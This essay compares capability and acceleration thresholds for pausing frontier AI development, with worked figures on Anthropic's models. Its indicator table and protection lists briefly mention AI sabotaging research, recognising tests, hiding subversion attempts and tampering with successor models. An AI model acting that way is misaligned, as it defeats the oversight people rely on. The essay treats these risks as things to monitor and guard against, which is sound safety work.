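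The best reason to prefer a capability threshold is that it gives advance warning, since AI has to become good at research before it can speed research up. The warning fails when tests saturate, meaning that models get nearly everything right and their scores are too similar to tell them apart. Chan and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated all of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests by February 2026. Companies can still use an easy test to rule out danger in a model that fails it, but not to determine whether a model that passes is dangerous. They can write harder tests, but this takes time, and Anthropic has recently finished a new internal model about every six weeks.

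### Davidson's threefold pace

Davidson (2025), in *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress*, uses both acceleration and capability as triggers. The proposal is a rough note for Forethought, on which he asked for feedback. His danger level is AI that could make a company's software progress three times as fast as in 2020–2023. Software progress includes better training methods, data, prompts and tools, but not extra chips. If the compute needed to train a model of a given ability used to halve every 12 months, it would halve every 4 months at the danger level, falling to an eighth within a year. Davidson compares this to going from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 in one year with no more training compute. He thinks reaching the danger level would probably take AI that can automate more than three quarters of AI research tasks.

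Progress might soon become faster still, so Davidson wants companies to act on either of two earlier warning signs. The first is that a company doubles its pace of software progress, making three years' worth in 18 months or less, and AI is plausibly the cause. The second is that AI can do so many research tasks on its own that it might soon triple the pace.

The 18-month window makes it less likely that one lucky period will trigger the warning. A year's progress in six months is enough to trigger it if AI is very likely, rather than just plausibly, the cause. Companies would measure their progress every two months and use randomised trials and staff surveys to help determine the cause. A company that sees three years of progress in 18 months but doesn't know why should pause at least until it finds out.

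The test of research tasks guards against a sudden jump. It must be very implausible that a model could fail the test and still triple the pace of progress, but the test doesn't have to measure the speedup accurately. In Davidson's example, the test has ten tasks, and the company argues that a model that can't do five of them alone won't speed up progress much. As models get close to passing, the company writes a harder test. If a model passes and the company still doubts that it is dangerous, it pauses and lets a few employees try the model in a controlled trial. If the company then decides to go ahead, it reviews the decision monthly for six months and sets a new test that would make it pause again if a model passes it.

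A company that sees either warning sign must pause development unless it has strong protections. Davidson gives priority to three:

- security that can withstand a well-resourced state as well as the company's own best AI;
- training, confinement and monitoring good enough to stop a misaligned model from tampering with its successors;
- a responsible outside organisation that approves high-stakes decisions, including any decision to improve capabilities rapidly.

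He also wants a stated speed limit on AI development, which a company could break to avoid falling behind a demonstrably less cautious rival. He is least sure about a rule requiring a company to use, for instance, twice as much compute to run AI for alignment research as for capabilities research.

Davidson's factor of three may be about equal to Anthropic's factor of two, because his covers only software progress and Anthropic's covers overall progress. If chips supply half of ordinary progress and their growth stays the same, tripling software progress doubles the overall pace. Likewise, METR's estimate of 1.9 for Anthropic implies that software progress was about 2.8 times as fast as before. At that rate, the 13 months from October 2025 to November 2026 would bring three years of software progress at the earlier pace. Anthropic would then have passed Davidson's warning sign and come close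 to his danger level, and would have had to pause unless it had his protections in place. This calculation is rough because it assumes an even split between chips and software, and because METR compared the new pace with 2024 and 2025, not with 2020–2023.

### One rule for every company

Anterola and colleagues want a minimum threshold that every company could accept and outsiders could check, with companies free to set stricter ones. A company crosses this minimum when a model causes progress at least five times as fast as the trend for at least three months.

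Anterola and colleagues derive the rule from existing policies. At Anthropic's threshold of twice the normal rate, a company makes one extra year of progress in a year. OpenAI's threshold is five times the normal rate for "several months", which they take to mean three. At that rate, a company makes 15 months of progress in three months, which is also one extra year. Google DeepMind gives no number, so its wording is compatible with the rule.

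To apply the rule, an evaluator takes each leading model's score on Epoch's capabilities index and fits a straight line to the company's scores from a fixed period, either 2018–2024 or 2024 alone. The slope of that line is the baseline. The recent rate is

rate = (new model's score − earlier model's score) ÷ time between them

The earlier model must be at least three months older. If the company releases models more often than every three months, the evaluator goes back two or more models. The company has crossed the threshold if the recent rate is at least five times the baseline.

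Claude Mythos Preview scored 161 on Anthropic's version of the index. Claude Opus 4.5, released 134 days earlier, scored 145, so the recent rate was 43.6 points a year. For the baseline, Anterola and colleagues used the gain from Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was 16 points in 357 days, or 16.4 a year. The recent rate is 2.7 times the baseline, well short of 5 times. Replacing Opus 4.5 with Opus 4.6, which was released only 61 days before Mythos Preview, raises the ratio to 3.3. These results are slightly imprecise because Anterola and colleagues read the scores off a chart.

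Mythos Preview beat Opus 4.5 by 16 points and would have needed a 30-point lead to cross the threshold. Even over the minimum period of three months, a company would need a gain of about 20 points, which is the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 on the public index.

The rule is also more lenient than its derivation suggests, because it tests only the rate of progress and not the amount of extra progress. A company that went four times as fast as normal for a year would make three extra years of progress without crossing the rule's threshold. At 1.9 times its old rate, Anthropic would be far below that threshold, even though it has announced that it met its own.

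Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that the rule is backward-looking, which they see as a reason for every company to accept it as a minimum. The rule also doesn't establish that AI caused a faster pace, so they suggest checking whether scores on AI research tasks have also risen faster, and whether the company's compute for training or experiments rose abruptly. They also note that Epoch's scores can change when it adds benchmarks, and that scores depend on the software around a model and the compute it uses for each answer.

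### Fourteen indicators

Chan and colleagues propose 14 indicators of how far AI has automated a company's research and whether people can still oversee it. They don't specify what level of any indicator would require a company to act.

| Indicator | Feasibility | A main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| AI's scores on research tasks | High | Tests saturate and differ from real work |
| AI alone compared with people, and with people using AI | Moderate | Results depend on the people's skill |
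| Share of staged sabotage that oversight systems catch | Low to moderate | Doesn't show whether AI would try it unprompted |
| Tests for misaligned behaviour | High | Models can recognise tests |
| Fall in the compute needed for a given ability | Moderate to high | Doesn't separate causes |
| Staff surveys on AI use and productivity | High | Answers are subjective |
| AI's part in high-stakes decisions | Low to moderate | Staff may understate it |
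| How researchers spend their time | Moderate | Time is a poor guide to output |
| Defects in AI's work, by level of human review | Low to moderate | Reviewers miss some defects |
| Real attempts by AI to subvert research | Low to moderate | AI may hide them |
| Number of researchers and spread of their performance | Moderate to high | Funding and strategy also affect hiring |
| How the company divides its compute | Moderate to high | Companies may use different categories |
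| Compute as a share of research spending | High | Also rises with chip prices |
| What AI may do without human approval | Moderate to high | Practice may differ from the rules |

These indicators could supplement a capability threshold by showing whether a company is using an ability that its models have. If a model can run experiments by itself but the rules require a person to approve each one, the pace of research may not change much yet. The indicators could also supplement an acceleration threshold by helping determine whether AI caused a speedup. Faster gains in compute efficiency are more likely to come from AI if the company has moved a lot of compute to its own agents than if it has doubled its research staff. OpenAI has already published one such figure, the 100-fold rise in the share of its research compute that went to internal coding with AI.

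Some combinations of trends would be worrying at any pace. Chan and colleagues give the example of AI taking a larger part in high-stakes decisions while the number of defects in its work rises. They also recommend comparing safety teams with capabilities teams, because a speedup is more dangerous if safety research doesn't speed up too.

Many of the indicators lag behind events, and some can move in unexpected directions. For example, the number of researchers might rise as automation advances, because people become more valuable while AI still can't do the last few tasks. Companies would collect most of the data themselves and might understate automation for fear of regulation, so Chan and colleagues want independent organisations to corroborate the figures. They suggest that companies report the most sensitive figures, such as how they divide their compute, confidentially to governments.

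### Four test cases

The table applies Davidson's warning signs, the rule from Anterola and colleagues, and an ordinary capability threshold to four awkward situations.

| Case | Capability threshold | Davidson | Anterola and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| A capable model that researchers hardly use | Crossed | Warning from the task test | Not crossed |
| Fast progress from compute alone | Not crossed | No warning, since chips don't count | Crossed if fast enough |
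| A company that catches up with rivals | Depends only on its models' abilities | Warning if AI plausibly helped | Crossed if it catches up fast enough |
| A company that withholds its best models | Crossed if it tests internal models | Warning if it measures them | Missed or delayed |

#### A capable model that researchers hardly use

Anthropic deliberately creates this situation in its trial of a 14-day wait before capabilities researchers can use a new model. During the wait, the model has no effect on the pace of research, but a thief could use it immediately, and the company could decide to do the same at any time. The capability threshold is therefore the better guide for security. There would be little reason to slow development yet, and the indicators for compute and permissions could confirm that the model was idle.

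#### Fast progress from compute alone

Growth in compute alone is unlikely to double the pace of progress for a whole year. In Anthropic's example, compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold in an ordinary year. If algorithms improve as usual, compute has to grow 27-fold to double the pace. The pace is more likely to double because one very large training run follows several modest ones. Training a model with about 12 times the compute of one finished three months earlier would raise the pace to five times the normal rate over those three months.

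Anterola and colleagues argue that faster progress may require more safety measures whatever its cause, because the risks from cyberattacks and weapons grow sooner. Reviewers also have less time. But a company that speeds up by buying chips has not started a feedback loop, and Davidson points out that rivals can roughly observe how much compute it has. Acceleration from compute is a good reason for more frequent tests and reports, but a weaker reason for a pause meant to stop AI from improving itself.

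#### A company that catches up with rivals

Suppose a company is 18 points behind the leaders on the index, and both normally gain 15 points a year. It hires people who know the leaders' methods and catches up in six months. It has gained 25.5 points in that time, 3.4 times its usual rate. If it had started 30 points behind and caught up just as quickly, it would have reached five times its usual rate and crossed the threshold, even though the world's best models were improving no faster than before.

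Anterola and colleagues mention an industry-wide trend as an alternative baseline. That helps when a company's own trend was unusually slow, but in this example both trends are 15 points a year, so switching baselines makes no difference. Counting only gains beyond the best existing model would solve the problem, but a company whose AI really was speeding up its research would go unnoticed until it overtook everyone else. The catch-up case also matters for Anthropic, whose estimated acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models.

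#### A company that withholds its best models

If Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview three months later, the same 16-point gain would have taken 225 days instead of 134, and the ratio would have been 1.6 instead of 2.7. Anterola and colleagues would rather date each model from when it became available inside the company, but that date is often secret. They suggest outside audits if companies delay releases to stay below the threshold.

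Companies also hold models back for good reasons. Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November to improve safety, so its public scores may now stay the same while its research continues. thezvi notes that without the internal models, Anthropic's record could look like a single jump at Mythos. A capability threshold can also miss internal progress if a company tests only the models it plans to release.

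### Choosing a convenient baseline

A company that wants to stay below an acceleration threshold can do a lot with the choice of baseline. The table divides the recent rate for Mythos Preview by three baselines that appear in published work:

| Baseline | Points a year | Ratio for Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 16.4 | 2.7 |
| Anthropic's later trend line | 13.6 | 3.2 |
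| Epoch's public index before April 2024 | 8.3 | 5.3 |

With the last of these, Mythos Preview would have crossed the fivefold threshold. The comparison is rough, because Anthropic's index and the public index use different benchmarks, but the period from 2018 to 2024 is one of the two that Anterola and colleagues would allow.

They do insist that the comparison period stay fixed. If a company's pace rises by 30% every year and it always compares itself with the year before, it will report a speedup of 1.3 each time, even though after three years it is working 2.2 times as fast as at the start.

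The choice of benchmarks may matter less than the assumed scale. Anterola and colleagues cite a finding by Ho and colleagues that the slope of the index doesn't change much with the benchmarks included. METR's alternative results for Anthropic, which range from 1.1 to 2.9, show the effect of the scale.

With a capability threshold, a company has other ways to get a reassuring answer. It can require a higher score, count only certain tasks, or not try very hard to get the best out of its model. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as giving the model several attempts or prompting it to reason step by step. It judged the risk of seriously underestimating its models to be low. There is no sign that it left these techniques out deliberately, but outsiders would find it hard to tell if another company did.

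Wording matters when a result is close to the threshold. According to Brinsa, the private version of Anthropic's August report gave a central estimate just below 2 and described it as more likely too high than too low, but also said that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than the published "less than a factor of 2".

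Companies sometimes have reasons to report high numbers. High test scores attract customers and staff, and prospectus law gives a company selling shares a reason to disclose acceleration early. But a company can advertise its scores and still deny that they show it has crossed a threshold. An outside body could limit this by fixing the baseline and the index in advance and also publishing the result under every reasonable alternative to them. It would also have to decide when to add new benchmarks, because a fixed set eventually becomes too easy.

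### Using both

Each kind of threshold misses cases that the other catches, which is a good argument for having both and attaching different consequences to each. A capability threshold could trigger security and monitoring, which a company needs before it starts using a model. An acceleration threshold could trigger longer waits before internal use, outside approval of new training runs and notice to governments. It would also catch AI help that the capability tests had missed.

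Clymer and colleagues similarly set different precautions for different thresholds. By the time AI automates most of a company's research, they want people to understand the details that matter for safety and to be able to detect AI agents misusing compute. They set a separate threshold for AI that could reach catastrophic capabilities quickly, for example within a year, using less than 100 times the leading developers' training compute and help from only a handful of people with ordinary technical skills. By then, they say, companies should have security against the best-resourced attackers and should rapidly tell their governments about new catastrophic risks. But they describe their thresholds as tools for communication, not triggers for action, and they propose no metric for rapid improvement because they think nobody can specify the evidence in advance.

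Combining the two thresholds has drawbacks. If a company must act when either threshold is crossed, it will have more false alarms. Two independent tests that each give a false alarm 10% of the time will give at least one 19% of the time. If the company has to act only when both are crossed, it will miss more real dangers. Two independent tests that each detect 80% of dangers will both detect a given danger only 64% of the time, while at least one will detect it 96% of the time. The company also has to maintain two sets of measurements, and critics can dispute two definitions.

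Anthropic's current policy combines acceleration and capability in one threshold, and meeting either part is enough to cross it. But the capability part requires models that could replace the company's entire research staff, and AI would probably have doubled the pace of progress long before then. The capability part therefore gives little advance warning, which is the main reason to have one. Anthropic says in the policy that it may be sensible to add thresholds that are earlier or easier to measure, with less demanding protections. For example, a threshold for AI that can run most experiments without help would restore some of the warning lost in February, when Anthropic dropped its threshold based on an entry-level researcher. But Anthropic would have to keep another definition up to date, and it has already rewritten its threshold for AI research three times this year.
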